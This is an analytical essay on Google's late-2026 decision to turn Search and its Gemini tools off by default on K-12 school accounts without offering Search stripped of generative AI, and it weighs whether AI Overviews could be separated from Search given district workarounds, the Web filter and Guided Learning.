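# Google's case that Search and AI cannot be separated for schools

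## Google's place in schools and the events before November 2026

Google is the main supplier of classroom technology to schools in the United States. In November 2026 it announced that school accounts for pupils from kindergarten through high school would have no access to Google Search or Google's AI tools until the school turned them on. It offered no version of Search without AI, so a school that wants to keep its pupils away from generative AI also has to give up Google Search on their accounts. Google says AI is now too deeply built into Search to be switched off separately.

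### What Google supplies

Teachers set work and pupils hand it in through Google Classroom. Google counts 150 million students and teachers worldwide among its users, a figure that gives only a rough idea of how many American children use it. In *Google will cut off search access for students*, an Associated Press report, Ortutay (2026) called the company "by far the dominant provider of education technology for U.S. schools". Many pupils also work on school-provided Chromebooks, which are laptops that run Google's operating system. In *Advancing education*, Google recommends Chromebooks partly because a school's IT staff can set the rules for all of them centrally, such as blocking malicious sites.

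Pupils sign in with a managed student account, which is a Google account issued by the school. Administrators, who are school or district employees, switch the account's services on and off. They have no control over a personal account that a pupil uses on a phone. Google divides its school package into Core Services and Additional Services, and its *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* lists Search as an Additional Service, alongside Maps, News and Translate.

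### The AI a pupil meets

Search used to answer a question with a list of links. A pupil who asked about the causes of the American Civil War had to open a few of them and read. An older kind of AI, which sorts and ranks existing pages, helps set the order of the links. Google now also shows AI Overviews, which are summaries written by AI, above the links. The pupil gets a paragraph or two on slavery and secession before reaching any historian's page, and can stop there. In AI Mode, another part of Search, the user converses with an AI and need not start from a list of links. The pupil could ask it what "secession" means, or ask for a shorter answer, and it would write a new reply.

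The Civil War example comes from Meltzer (2026), *Google promises to stop doing students' homework for them*, in the education news outlet Chalkbeat. She used it, along with a question about the volume of a cylinder, to show the difficulty chatbots create for teachers. A pupil can put either question to a chatbot and get a finished answer that is mostly correct.

Gemini is the name of both Google's family of AI models and its chatbot, which Google's *Gain AI knowledge and literacy* describes as a "personal, proactive AI assistant". Gemini Notebook is a tool for studying and questioning sources the user supplies, such as a textbook chapter and class notes. Pupils have to open either tool themselves, but AI Overviews appear automatically on ordinary results pages, and before November schools had little control over them. Meltzer reported that Google had not let schools disable AI Overviews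 and that getting rid of AI Mode took difficult technical workarounds. Robbie Torney heads AI assessments at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media. In *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, Torney went further than Meltzer and wrote that no parent, administrator or student could turn off the AI in Search.

Google was meanwhile making Search more like a chatbot. In May 2026 it redesigned the search box to handle the longer, more complicated questions people ask chatbots, according to Bloomberg's *Google Revamps Search for AI Era, Debuts Coding Tools* (2026). It also planned to add agents, programs that do tasks such as making a reservation.

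### August 2026: Gemini in Google Classroom

The dispute with schools began over Gemini, Google's chatbot. At the start of the 2025 school year, Google announced that it would turn Gemini on by default for pupils but, according to Torney, did not do so. In June 2026 it announced in a blog post that pupils of all ages would get Gemini in Google Classroom, and the new tab appeared in August. Pupils could use it to turn course materials into flashcards, make practice quizzes and study guides, get help with maths and writing assignments, and generate images.

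The change was narrower than some reports suggested. Jiang (2026) explained in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*, published in Education Week, that the tab appeared only in districts (the local bodies that run American public schools) that had already given pupils access to the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook. Gemini stayed off in districts that had switched it off for pupils.

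Some pupils under 18 could already use Gemini at school before August. The Associated Press wrote that Google had until then allowed it only for students 18 or older, but Jiang noted that some K-12 pupils had limited access through Google's school software. Torney described the old age limit as a default for Gemini inside Classroom, which fits the facts best. In August, a fifteen-year-old whose district had already approved the Gemini app could start using the chatbot in Classroom, alongside homework, without any new decision by the district.

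Google argued that the June post had given schools time to prepare and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time. But several administrators told the New York Times that they learned of the change only afterwards, and Michael Martin, the principal of a high school in Plymouth, Ohio, read about it in a news story. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, objected that districts had to decide almost at once, when staff normally have time to weigh a new feature before pupils get it. He told Jiang that schools would conclude they must manage technological change "whenever the tech industry decides we have to deal with it."

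Google's competitors were more cautious. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, is off by default on school accounts, and administrators can turn it on only for pupils aged 13 and over. OpenAI's free workspace for teachers excludes students, and Anthropic bars minors from its chatbot, Claude. By Jiang's count, Gemini was the only AI chatbot open to pupils of every age in K-12 schools. Torney, whose institute had rated the school version of Gemini "high risk" in January, complained that the rollout "defaults to adoption rather than permission".

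### September 2026: New York and Los Angeles

The country's two largest school districts had tried to keep chatbots out once before. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York City blocked it on school devices and networks a month later. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, reports that New York's chancellor was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT by May 2023 and that the Los Angeles superintendent was looking into looser rules by August. As late as March 2026, New York proposed a traffic-light scheme that put almost all pupil use of AI under yellow and left the decision to individual teachers. After a strong backlash, the current chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark", and the district paused its software purchases over the summer.

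The policy New York announced on 2 September was far stricter. For the 2026-27 school year, it bars generative AI that pupils use themselves from 2-K (the city's classes for two-year-olds) through eighth grade, when most pupils are 13 or 14. The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 pupils, two thirds of the system's enrolment, according to New York City's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026).

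High school pupils keep some access. All of them take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and what its risks are, and up to 50,000 can join one of five supervised pilots. Pupils in the English pilot use the tool for no more than 15 minutes a week, and those in one of the maths classes for no more than 20. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons. The city also makes exceptions for assistive technology, for pupils who are learning English and for career courses such as computer science. A coalition of pupils, parents, staff and outside experts will recommend next steps in April 2027.

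New York City's restrictions on AI in schools could cover Google Search, although the city's announcement did not mention Google. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, from New York City Public Schools, restricts only generative AI, which it defines as AI that makes something new, such as a passage of writing, a picture or a recording, when a user asks for it. In the lower grades, it rules out any "software that uses student-facing generative AI". Read literally, this covers a results page with an AI Overview at the top but not a page that only ranks links. It is unclear whether the city intended this. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that eight days before the school year began, the city had still not made clear which tools the ban would affect.

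Los Angeles acted on the same day, with a one-year moratorium that applies to all of the district's estimated 378,000 pupils, including those in high school. New York's ban covers only elementary and middle schools. The Associated Press later described the Los Angeles ban the same way, but the district confirmed the wider scope to Merod (2026), in *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*. Before the moratorium, pupils aged 13 and over could use approved AI tools once they had completed lessons in digital citizenship and reviewed the district's rules. The district says the restriction will stand while it reviews classroom uses and safeguards.

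The decision surprised even some of the district's own officials. Parents from the group Schools Beyond Screens had come to a committee meeting with prepared speeches and had to edit them on the spot. One changed her request to a thank-you mid-sentence. In practice, the moratorium is a software block on the laptops and tablets that the district issues, according to LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026), so it does not apply to pupils' own phones. The district has also reportedly used a third-party app to block AI Overviews (Merod, *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*, 2026).

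New York and Los Angeles were exceptions, since most districts had avoided outright bans. Meltzer reported in November that the Trump administration was considering whether to make schools adopt limits on screens, or let parents opt their children out, as a condition of the federal subsidies that help schools pay for internet access. Such a rule would put pressure on districts that had shown no wish to follow the two cities.

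### The announcement of 3 November

On 3 November 2026 Google gave up the August default. Chris Phillips, its vice president for education, set out the new policy in a company blog post, *Designing responsible AI for learning* (2026). *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google as saying that Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search would be "entirely off" for pupils until a school's administrators switched them on. Administrators can turn on each product separately, but Search comes with AI. On school accounts, Google is replacing AI Overviews with Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that leads a pupil through a problem with questions and steps and withholds the finished answer. Phillips told Meltzer that a school that "simply wants AI off" has "the choice to not have search on at all", because AI is deeply integrated into Search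 and Google cannot just turn it off. Yet Google ran a search engine for some twenty-five years before it put AI-written summaries at the top of the page, so it is unclear why it cannot offer schools Search without AI.

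## What the new controls let a school choose

Google's new settings cover Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search on managed student accounts. Each will stay off until an administrator turns it on. The settings don't affect pupils' personal accounts or the general public. *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026) reports that a pupil who tries to search while Search is off will see a notice from the school saying that Search is unavailable.

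### The timetable and the open details

Google has not given schools a date, but according to Schwartz, it promised to "share more specifics with schools in the coming months", early enough for them to prepare. Rojas (2026), in *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*, cites the New York Times for a date of early 2027, and LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026) gives January. Either date would fall in the middle of the school year, during the moratoriums in New York and Los Angeles. New York's coalition will not recommend next steps until April, so the city will probably have to decide what to do about Search before then.

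It is also unclear what Search will look like in a school that turns it on, though every account includes generative AI. Meltzer reported that Guided Learning would replace AI Overviews on school accounts, and LA School Report calls Guided Learning the default. Radar Digital's *Google will block Search in schools that refuse AI* (2026) describes two modes for schools, one with AI Overviews and AI Mode and the other built on Guided Learning. Google's own description is narrower. Search will take a pupil through a problem in steps when it recognises a request for "certain types of homework help", such as a pasted physics problem or a request for help with a book report, but presumably not when a pupil looks up a museum's opening hours. Ross (2026), in *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*, advises districts to confirm the options before they plan around them.

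Until now, as Jiang explained, the Gemini tab has appeared in Classroom only where a district already allowed the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook. Ortutay reports that schools will be able to set each tool individually. But if that requirement remains, a district that wants Gemini only in Classroom, where teachers set the work, may have to turn on one of the other tools as well.

### Defaults, products and features

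A service's default is its state before anyone at the school changes its settings. Product control lets an administrator turn a whole service, such as Search, on or off. Feature control lets the administrator remove one part of a service and keep the rest, for example by taking AI Overviews out of Search.

Google is changing the default and offers schools control over each product, but not over the AI features inside Search. Many parents and teachers want that control, and so do some Google employees. *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026) reports that hundreds of employees signed a petition in November asking the company to let schools turn off AI features "without disrupting their ability to use search as a whole".

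Some of what Google announced in November already existed. Google's *Guardians guide to AI in education* had already told parents that administrators could turn individual services on and off for school accounts, including Search, Maps and Play. Google's *How we're working to keep students safe in the AI age* also gave Gemini as an example of a feature that stayed off for teenage pupils until administrators turned it on. The biggest change is to the default for Search, which pupils have routinely used until now.

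The default settings apply in any district where nobody changes them. In August, an administrator who had missed Google's June blog post could find a Gemini tab in Classroom that no one had asked for. Under the new rules, an administrator who misses the notice gets no AI, which is an improvement for schools that want time to think. But that administrator's pupils also lose Google Search, and teachers would notice on the first morning. Almost every district, including those with no strong view on AI, will therefore have to decide whether to turn Search back on, which also turns its AI features back on.

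A district can leave Gemini and Gemini Notebook off and still turn Search on, as Google confirmed in a post on X on the day of the announcement. It loses Search only if it also refuses the AI inside Search. Some of the reporting made the arrangement sound like a single switch. Education Week introduced *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026) with the news that Google would give schools an "on/off" switch for AI. McNeal wrote that schools restricting Google's AI tools would lose Search as well, which is wrong if read literally.

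Ortutay described the separate settings correctly but overstated the restriction by adding that schools cannot turn off AI altogether if they want to use Google products. Ross points out that pupils in a district that refuses AI will keep Google Classroom, Docs, Sheets and Drive.

Google's announcement of the policy probably added to the confusion. Ortutay and colleagues note that the blog post does not explicitly rule out Search without AI. Phillips made clear to reporters that schools could not have Search without AI. He spoke of a school that "simply wants AI off" and did not separate the chatbot from the summaries on a results page. An administrator who read only the post would have learned about four products with separate settings, and could easily have missed that one of them, Search, comes with AI.

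### Four requests a district might make

Suppose pupils in a biology class search Google for "mitochondria". According to Altavena (2026), in *A big fight over a little box of text*, they would first see an AI Overview with a diagram of this part of the cell, which supplies its energy, and a short list of its functions, with Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica as sources. Under the new controls, what the class sees depends on what the district wants and whether Google has a setting for it.

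| What the district wants | What the administrator does | What pupils get on school accounts | Does Google offer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Turns on all four products | Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom, and Search with AI | Yes |
| Search but no chatbot | Turns on Search and leaves the three Gemini products off | Links, together with the AI features in Search | Partly, because AI Mode is a chatbot inside Search |
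| No generative AI at all | Leaves all four products off | No Google Search, and a notice from the school | Yes, but pupils lose Search |
| Search with links only | Has no setting to use | Nothing, because Google has no such version | No |

Control over individual products doesn't meet the request for Search without a chatbot. An administrator can leave Gemini off, but a pupil can still ask AI Mode about mitochondria and then ask follow-up questions. If Google offers schools a version of Search built on Guided Learning, that may meet the request, since Ross understands that it would replace open-ended chat, though pupils would still be using generative AI.

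Leaving all four products off would remove the chatbot and the AI in Search, but a district that wants no generative AI at all may still need to check the other services its pupils use. McNeal mentions Help me write, a Google tool that drafts text for the user, as one of many AI features across Google's products. Google does not name it in its list of four.

Los Angeles had shown interest in Search with links only, according to Radar Digital. New York may need it for pupils up to eighth grade if the city decides its ban covers AI Overviews. The city's high schools have looser rules and might want a different setting.

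The separate settings also let a district give its pupils the Gemini chatbot without the search engine, though hardly anyone is likely to want that. There is no way for a district to offer the search engine and leave out the AI.

### Whether schools have a real choice

Google argues that the new settings put schools in charge. It wrote in its post that schools should have control over AI in their classrooms and that it wanted school leaders to use AI products "as they see fit". At a virtual briefing the day before the announcement, Phillips said Google was excited about changes that would promote "productive struggle", the idea that pupils learn by working at problems that are hard but within their reach. He added that a school that was "not comfortable with that" and wanted AI off could choose not to have Search on at all.

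Google's case has some merit. A school that objects mainly to chatbots can now keep Gemini out by doing nothing, which answers Torney's complaint in August that Google's rollout favoured adoption over permission. Google also doesn't force any district to turn Search on. But Phillips treats a school's objection to AI as a reason to give up Search, even though most of the schools concerned don't object to a list of links.

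Eisha Buch, head of teaching and learning at Common Sense Media, told Meltzer that Google was offering schools a "choice that isn't really a choice". She called the chance of schools and pupils avoiding Google Search "slim to none". If she is right, the option to refuse has little practical value, because almost no school will use it and Google has little reason to fear that one might. Buch also argued that Google could work on letting schools turn off AI Overviews and keep Search. That argument holds even if her prediction is wrong, because a district ready to leave Google might still prefer to stay if it could have the links alone.

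Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, was angrier. At a meeting of the board's AI committee on 13 November, she called the announcement a "very cynical effort" to hold districts hostage, according to Merod. She thought the timing was no coincidence, since Google had acted two months after the country's two largest districts restricted AI. The timing does suggest that Google was responding to the restrictions, but it doesn't show whether Google meant to punish districts. In the same announcement, Google withdrew the Gemini default that had angered schools in August, which looks more like a concession than a punishment. Ross sensibly sets motive aside and writes that, whatever Google intended, the policy puts more pressure on schools to accept generative AI in Search.

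Josh Golin, executive director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, wants schools to turn off Google's AI tools as soon as they can, an option Buch thinks they will not use. In a statement reported by Ortutay, Golin urged schools not to worry about losing Search. He sees the loss as a chance to find "more privacy-protective alternatives" and to teach pupils to do more substantial research than typing a query and clicking on a result. He also accused Google of using its place in schools to develop "lifetime brand loyalty".

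Buch and Golin both think Google's AI is bad for pupils, but they disagree about how much a school loses without Google Search. Buch says Google is making schools "take search away from kids". Golin thinks pupils would lose one company's search engine and could use another. His position is more favorable to Google than hers in one respect, because it makes Phillips's choice a real one. If a district can easily move its pupils to a good alternative, schools are free to refuse Google's product. If the move is hard, Buch's description is more accurate.

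The early evidence favours Buch. Jack Kelanic, the chief information officer of the Los Angeles district, told a committee meeting in November that the district was not bound to Google's products and could "change the default search engine literally overnight." But by late November Los Angeles had not announced such a change, and had kept Google Search with AI Overviews removed. Ortutay and colleagues report that schools are considering other search providers and, in some cases, dropping Google products entirely, so this could change once the new settings take effect.

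### Leaving Google Search on a Chromebook

Kelanic is probably right that the switch itself is quick, because IT staff manage Chromebooks centrally and don't have to change them one by one. The district would leave Search off for its pupils and make another search engine the default. Pupils would go on using Classroom and Docs. The new settings apply to student accounts, so teachers could keep Google Search, but they would then see different results from their pupils when preparing lessons.

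Choosing the replacement is harder. Ross tells districts to check an alternative's AI features, its privacy practices and its compatibility with the systems they already use. Candidates include Microsoft's Bing and DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy. Both began adding AI-written answers in 2023, so a district could leave Google over AI Overviews and find something similar on a rival's results page. To enforce a ban, the district would need a way to turn those answers off for every pupil at once, because pupils could reverse a preference set in the browser.

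Google's privacy assurances to schools are weaker for Search than they may sound. Google tells parents that its Workspace services carry no advertising, but in the same guide it lists Search as a service outside Workspace. Its promise not to train its AI models on school data without permission covers the Core Services, and Search is an Additional Service. Torney also reported in August that Google was adding a search-history setting to school accounts, including those of pupils under 18. The setting is on by default and uses saved activity and location data to personalise recommendations. A rival would not necessarily treat pupils' data better. A district would have to read the rival's terms with the same care, and might find that they were not written with schoolchildren in mind.

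The district would also have to review its filters. Rules on the Chromebook itself, such as a block on malicious sites, should keep working whichever search engine a pupil uses. But Google also promises to block pupils' access to inappropriate content, and another company's filter may not block the same pages. Staff would have to test the new search engine, including its image results, before giving it to seven-year-olds.

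A district that changes its search engine keeps AI-written answers out of work done on school accounts. Even a careful switch gives it much less influence over homework, because pupils can still use ChatGPT, or Google Search with all its AI features, on their own phones.

Some districts are trying to keep Google Search and remove the AI themselves. Los Angeles disabled AI Mode on pupils' devices at the start of the school year, but not for teachers and other staff. Several members of Schools Beyond Screens spoke at the committee meeting on Friday 13 November, and by the following Monday AI Overviews were gone too. The district made no announcement, so the group asked parents to film their children's laptop screens to confirm the change. District officials describe the suspension as temporary. In Virginia, Fairfax County's schools have reportedly developed browser plug-ins that remove AI Overviews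 from Google's results. Altavena reports that Chicago is also resisting Google's terms, and that software companies are now competing to sell districts a workaround.

This kind of workaround gives pupils something close to Search with links only, but the district has to provide and maintain it. TechSpot's *Google says AI can't be separated from Search* (2026) points out that Google offers no setting to remove AI Overviews and that the districts' tools depend on how Google structures its results pages. If Google redesigns those pages, a filter could stop working, and pupils would see the summaries again until someone fixed it. A large district may have the staff to do this, or the money to pay a software company. A small one may find it easier to use another search engine.

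## What it means to say that AI is integrated into Search

Los Angeles and Fairfax County have removed AI Overviews from pupils' results pages but kept the links. This seems to contradict Google's position that it cannot separate AI from Search. Whether it does depends on what Google means by "AI" and "cannot".

### The argument behind Phillips's claim

Ortutay and colleagues report that Phillips, explaining Google's reason, told the New York Times that "Search and AI are deeply integrated" and that pupils at schools that ban AI "will not have access to search". Meltzer, who also spoke to him, paraphrased him as saying that Google cannot just turn the AI off.

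In the remarks these reporters quote directly, Phillips calls Search and AI integrated but does not call them inseparable. The stronger claim comes from paraphrases, which differ even within one article. Ortutay and colleagues write both that Google "will not separate" Search from its AI tools and that Google has said doing so is "not possible". Districts can try to change Google's mind if it is unwilling, but if it is unable, they can only find another search engine or do without one.

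Google has not set out its reasoning step by step, but its statements amount to an argument with three premises:

1. AI is part of Search.
2. Google cannot take the AI out of Search.
3. Schools should control the AI in their classrooms.

The conclusion is that a school's control over the AI in Search has to be control over Search as a whole.

Google has stated the opening premise in its marketing, announcing at its 2026 developer conference that "Google Search is now AI Search", according to TechRadar's *‘Search and AI are deeply integrated’*. The premise about schools comes from the company's November post, where Phillips wrote that schools should have control over classroom AI. The premise that Google cannot remove the AI rests on his remarks to reporters.

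The conclusion follows only if "AI" means the same thing throughout the argument. New York's policy covers only generative AI. Search also relies on an older kind that sorts existing pages, which nobody in the dispute has asked Google to remove. If "AI" covers both kinds, Google is probably right that Search could not work well without it, but that would not show that Search needs generative AI, the kind schools want to control. To address the schools' request, Google needs to show that it cannot leave out AI Overviews and AI Mode.

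The slogan about "AI Search" does not settle whether Search and AI can be separated for schools. Google can define its product as search with AI, so that a page of plain links no longer counts as Google Search, but the name doesn't matter to a district that wants those links.

### One search, step by step

Suppose a pupil types "causes of the civil war" into Google on a school Chromebook. Google's software has already fetched billions of web pages and built an index of what is on each one, much like the index of a book.

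Google's systems first interpret the query, partly with AI. They correct any misspelling and guess, perhaps from the pupil's location, that the pupil means the American Civil War and not the English or Spanish one. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president, gave dates for the main AI systems in a 2022 blog post, *How AI powers great search results*. Google introduced RankBrain, which relates words to concepts, in 2015. In 2019 it added BERT, which interprets each word using the words around it. "What caused the Civil War" and "what the Civil War caused" contain the same words, but only the first calls for pages about slavery and secession. By 2022, according to Nayak, Google used BERT in almost every English search.

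The systems then look for pages that might answer the query, some of which will not contain the pupil's words. For example, a page headed "Why the South seceded" may never mention "causes". Since 2018 Google has used another AI system, neural matching, to connect queries with such pages.

Google ranks the candidate pages using many signals, such as how closely a page fits the query and which other sites link to it, and RankBrain helps decide which pages come first. Google then chooses an excerpt to show under each link. It may also show a longer passage from one page at the top, called a featured snippet. AI helps pick the passage, but the words come from a website, and the pupil can click through and find them there.

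With an AI Overview, by contrast, a Gemini model writes a few paragraphs that appear on no single page. It does this when Google's systems determine that a summary would help, using material from pages that Search has found and linking to some of its sources. The results page also offers AI Mode, where the pupil can ask a follow-up question. The model may then run several more searches of its own before it replies.

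| Step | What Google's systems do with the query | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting | Work out which civil war the pupil means and what the pupil wants to know about it | Analyses the pupil's words |
| Finding pages | Pull candidates from the index, including pages that use other words | Matches the query to existing pages |
| Ranking | Put the candidates in order | Sorts existing pages |
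| Choosing excerpts | Print a passage from each page under its link | Selects existing text |
| AI Overview | Summarise several pages above the links | Writes new text |
| AI Mode | Answer follow-up questions in a conversation | Writes new text |

The dependence between these steps runs mostly one way. An AI Overview needs the earlier steps, because the model draws on pages that Search has found. The list of links doesn't need the Overview. Google could rank pages about the Civil War and stop there, and it did so for years. RankBrain had been at work in Search for about nine years before Google launched AI Overviews for the American public in May 2024. (Ortutay and colleagues date the launch to 2025, which is a year too late.)

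Google's systems may not separate sorting from writing as neatly as the table does, because a model that can write may also help to sort. In 2021 Google introduced MUM, a model that can both understand and generate language, and used it to recognise the many names people around the world used when searching for Covid vaccines. This improved the search results, but searchers saw no text written by MUM. Google may well use Gemini models in similar ways now. If so, removing every generative model from Search would change the ranking.

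Schools have not asked for that, and New York's definition would not cover a model that only helps order links. A district that objects to AI Overviews and AI Mode wants Google to stop showing pupils what is in the last two rows of the table, regardless of which models Google uses in the other four rows.

Google has drawn a similar complaint about its email service. Tsai (2026), in *Google Ties Search in Schools to Gemini*, quotes a commenter on the forum Hacker News who says users cannot turn off Gmail's generative features without also losing older ones, such as automatic inbox sorting. The commenter accepts that Google can use language models to improve the older features, but objects to a single setting for both. This is one user's complaint, and Gmail's settings are weak evidence of how Google built Search. But it shows how a company can put two kinds of AI under one setting even when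 users can easily tell them apart.

### Three meanings of "cannot"

Google's claim that it cannot take AI out of Search could mean that this is technically impossible, so that Search would not work at all without generative AI, however much Google spent on it. It could also mean that Google could remove the AI, but only with serious drawbacks, such as much worse results or a second version of Search that its engineers would have to maintain. Or it could mean that Google could remove it with acceptable drawbacks but has decided not to, which is often what a shop assistant means by "we can't do that".

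What Google has to justify depends on which of these readings is correct. If separating AI from Search for schools is impossible, Google has nothing more to justify. If it is expensive, Google should be able to estimate the cost, and schools could then argue about whether a company of its size ought to pay it. If Google has simply decided against it, the description "deeply integrated" doesn't explain that decision.

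The history of Search is strong but not conclusive evidence that Google could separate it from AI summaries. As recently as early 2024, Google ran a search engine that used AI to sort results but not to write summaries. Search has changed a great deal since then, and engineers can build a product in a way that makes an old arrangement hard to restore. But Ortutay and colleagues write that users now get AI answers to "many" searches, which implies that some searches still don't produce them. In those cases, Google delivers a results page without an AI Overview, using the same index and ranking systems.

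Some Google employees also seem to regard the policy as a choice. Those who signed the November petition called it a "decision", which fits a product that Google could offer but doesn't. The wording is weak evidence about the engineering, since anyone at the company could have signed, whether or not they worked on Search.

In NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026), former Google employee Tracy Pizzo suggested a reason for the decision that Google may prefer not to discuss, which is that an off switch for schools could weaken its position in antitrust cases. If Pizzo is right, Google has a legal motive for withholding the switch, and that motive would make sense only if the switch were feasible.

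### The Web filter

Google has built a results page without AI Overviews. In May 2024, the same week it launched AI Overviews in the United States, it added a filter called Web. The filter sits alongside those for images, videos and news, and shows only text links. A pupil who searched for the causes of the Civil War and then chose Web would see links to pages from museums, encyclopedias and history departments, with no summary above them.

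Google's help pages have described AI Overviews as a core feature that users cannot turn off, and then told users who want only links to select the Web filter. In that advice, "cannot turn off" plainly means that Google provides no permanent setting for it, since Google can show results without a summary. Phillips may have been using the words in the same way.

The filter is good evidence that Google could separate Search and AI in 2024, and it largely refutes the claim that the task is impossible. It is weaker evidence of how much a school version would cost, because the filter does much less than a district needs. The user has to select it after searching, when the AI Overview may already have appeared. A pupil who finds the links tedious can return to the ordinary results with one click. The filter also removes things teachers may want to keep, such as maps and the boxes of basic facts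 that Google shows beside some results.

Google marks a request for the Web filter with a short code in the address of the results page, and some users have set their browsers to add the code to every search. Because a district manages its Chromebooks centrally, a technically confident administrator could try the same on all of them. Searches from the address bar would then show only links, although pupils could still switch to the ordinary results unless the district blocked those too.

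None of this helps a school that leaves Search off under the new policy, since the filter is part of Search. The school would have to turn on Search, with its AI, and then direct pupils to the filter. Districts have no version of the filtered page that administrators can turn on and prevent pupils from turning off.

### AI Mode and the block in Los Angeles

Schools could already keep AI Mode away from pupils before November, though not easily. It is still easier to block than AI Overviews, because a conversation in AI Mode has its own page, which a web filter can block as it would a gambling site. An AI Overview appears on the same page as the links, so a filter has to let the page through and remove only the overview.

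Los Angeles blocked AI Mode first, for pupils but not for staff. Search still worked for pupils without its chatbot, while teachers had both. Torney said in August that nobody could turn off the AI in Search. That was a fair description of Google's own settings, but Los Angeles has since shown that a determined district can get around them.

AI Overviews were removed later, and reports disagree about when. Ortutay and colleagues date the change to the weekend after the committee meeting of 13 November. Merod reported in K-12 Dive on 1 December that the district had used a third-party app to block AI Overviews "since putting its own restrictions in place in September".

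The November date is more likely. Lee's group noticed a change over a particular weekend, and the district then confirmed it. If AI Overviews had been missing since September, it is hard to see why pupils would have started talking about it in mid-November. Merod's sentence may mean only that the block came sometime after the September moratorium. Or the district may have installed the app in September to enforce the moratorium and extended it to AI Overviews two months later, which would make both accounts correct.

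How much the block proves depends on when it started. If it started in September, it had kept working through about three months of changes to Google's results pages when Merod wrote, but a filter started in mid-November would have run for only about two weeks, too short a time to know how often it will fail.

It is also unclear how thorough the block is. Hunt (2026) writes in *Lausd blocks Google AI overview on student computers* that the district has blocked "most" student access. That could mean that some devices or searches still show the summaries, or the wording may just be cautious. The parents' videos show that the block worked on the laptops they filmed, but a few clips cannot show that it works across the whole district.

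The district has not explained its method. It said that it had acted to keep pupils' experience "age-appropriate and safe", and that it regularly reviews its safeguards, including third-party tools. Ortutay and colleagues infer that it probably used one of those tools. Such a tool might alter the pupil's request before it reaches Google, for instance by adding the code for the Web filter, or it might hide the summary after Google's page arrives. In the second case, a Gemini model has still written its paragraphs on the Civil War, but the pupil never sees them.

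TechSpot's headline reads "Google says AI can't be separated from Search – Los Angeles schools did it anyway". The schools did separate the two on pupils' screens, but they may not have done so on Google's computers. If the software only hides the AI summary, the block shows that a results page remains usable without the summary, but not that Google could easily stop producing it. Google's engineers are still much better placed to do that than a school district, because they control the page before it leaves the company.

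The difference hardly matters to a teacher. A pupil who sees only links has to open them, whether or not Google has also generated a hidden summary. The block is therefore strong evidence that Search is useful to schools without AI Overviews. It also suggests that blocking them isn't very expensive, since a public school district did it with outside software, perhaps over a weekend. But the district has not published what it spent, and it has maintained the block for only a short time so far.

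### Different accounts, different AI

Google's plans for school accounts weaken its case further. To replace AI Overviews with Guided Learning on those accounts, Google's systems must recognise that an account belongs to a pupil and withhold the usual summary. The same query about the Civil War would then produce one kind of AI for a parent on a personal account and another for a child on a school account, while the ranking of the links underneath need not change.

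If Google can replace the AI Overview with Guided Learning, it can presumably also remove the Overview without replacing it, so that the pupil's results page would begin with the links.

Google may already intend to do this for many searches. If AI Overviews are gone from school accounts and Guided Learning appears only for some kinds of homework help, as the passage Schwartz quotes suggests, a search for a museum's opening hours should return an ordinary page of results. For such searches, Google would be giving pupils the pages it says it cannot offer. But it hasn't said what these searches will show, and it may include some other AI feature.

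Tsai also quotes a report that gives the other description of the plan, with one mode built on AI Overviews and another on Guided Learning. Under this description too, Google would maintain two versions of Search for schools and let administrators pick one. A third version with only links would need testing and support like the others, but it wouldn't need a new teaching feature or a model to write the lessons.

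Guided Learning is therefore the best evidence that Google has made a decision about what to offer. The Web filter dates from 2024, and Los Angeles relied on third-party software, but Guided Learning is Google's own current design for these accounts. Google began with a pilot in selected American schools and may still find the feature harder to run than expected, but that would not affect a page without Guided Learning.

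### What publishers can control

Google also gives website owners some control over AI Overviews, which is easily confused with the control that schools want. A publisher can add an instruction called "nosnippet" to a page. Google may still list the page, but it will not show an excerpt or feed the page's text to the model that writes AI Overviews and AI Mode answers. A similar instruction covers only a marked part of a page, and another limits how much text Google may use.

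These instructions apply only to a publisher's own content and don't control whether a user sees an AI Overview. Suppose an encyclopedia puts "nosnippet" on its article about the Civil War. A pupil who searches for the causes of the war will probably still get an AI summary based on other sites. The encyclopedia's link may appear below it with no excerpt, which gives the pupil less reason to click on it. A school therefore can't use these instructions to keep AI Overviews from its pupils unless the rest of the web uses them too.

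The instruction shows that Google can rank a page while keeping it out of the summary, so its systems must treat the two uses separately. That fits the sequence in the table, where the model writes its summary after other systems have found the pages. It modestly supports the view that Google could stop before the summary, but it is much weaker evidence than Guided Learning because it concerns pages, not accounts.

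### The replies open to Google

Google could defend Phillips's claim in several ways. Reporters have not quoted it making any of the arguments below, though some are close to what Phillips said.

Google could say that ranking itself relies on AI, so a school that "simply wants AI off", in Phillips's phrase, is asking for something that no modern search engine can provide. It is true that ranking relies on AI, and without RankBrain, BERT and their successors, the pupil's search for the causes of the Civil War would probably return worse pages. But schools have not asked Google to remove AI from ranking. The argument would also apply to Bing and DuckDuckGo, which rank pages by software too, so a school that rejected all AI in this broad sense would have to give up every search engine.

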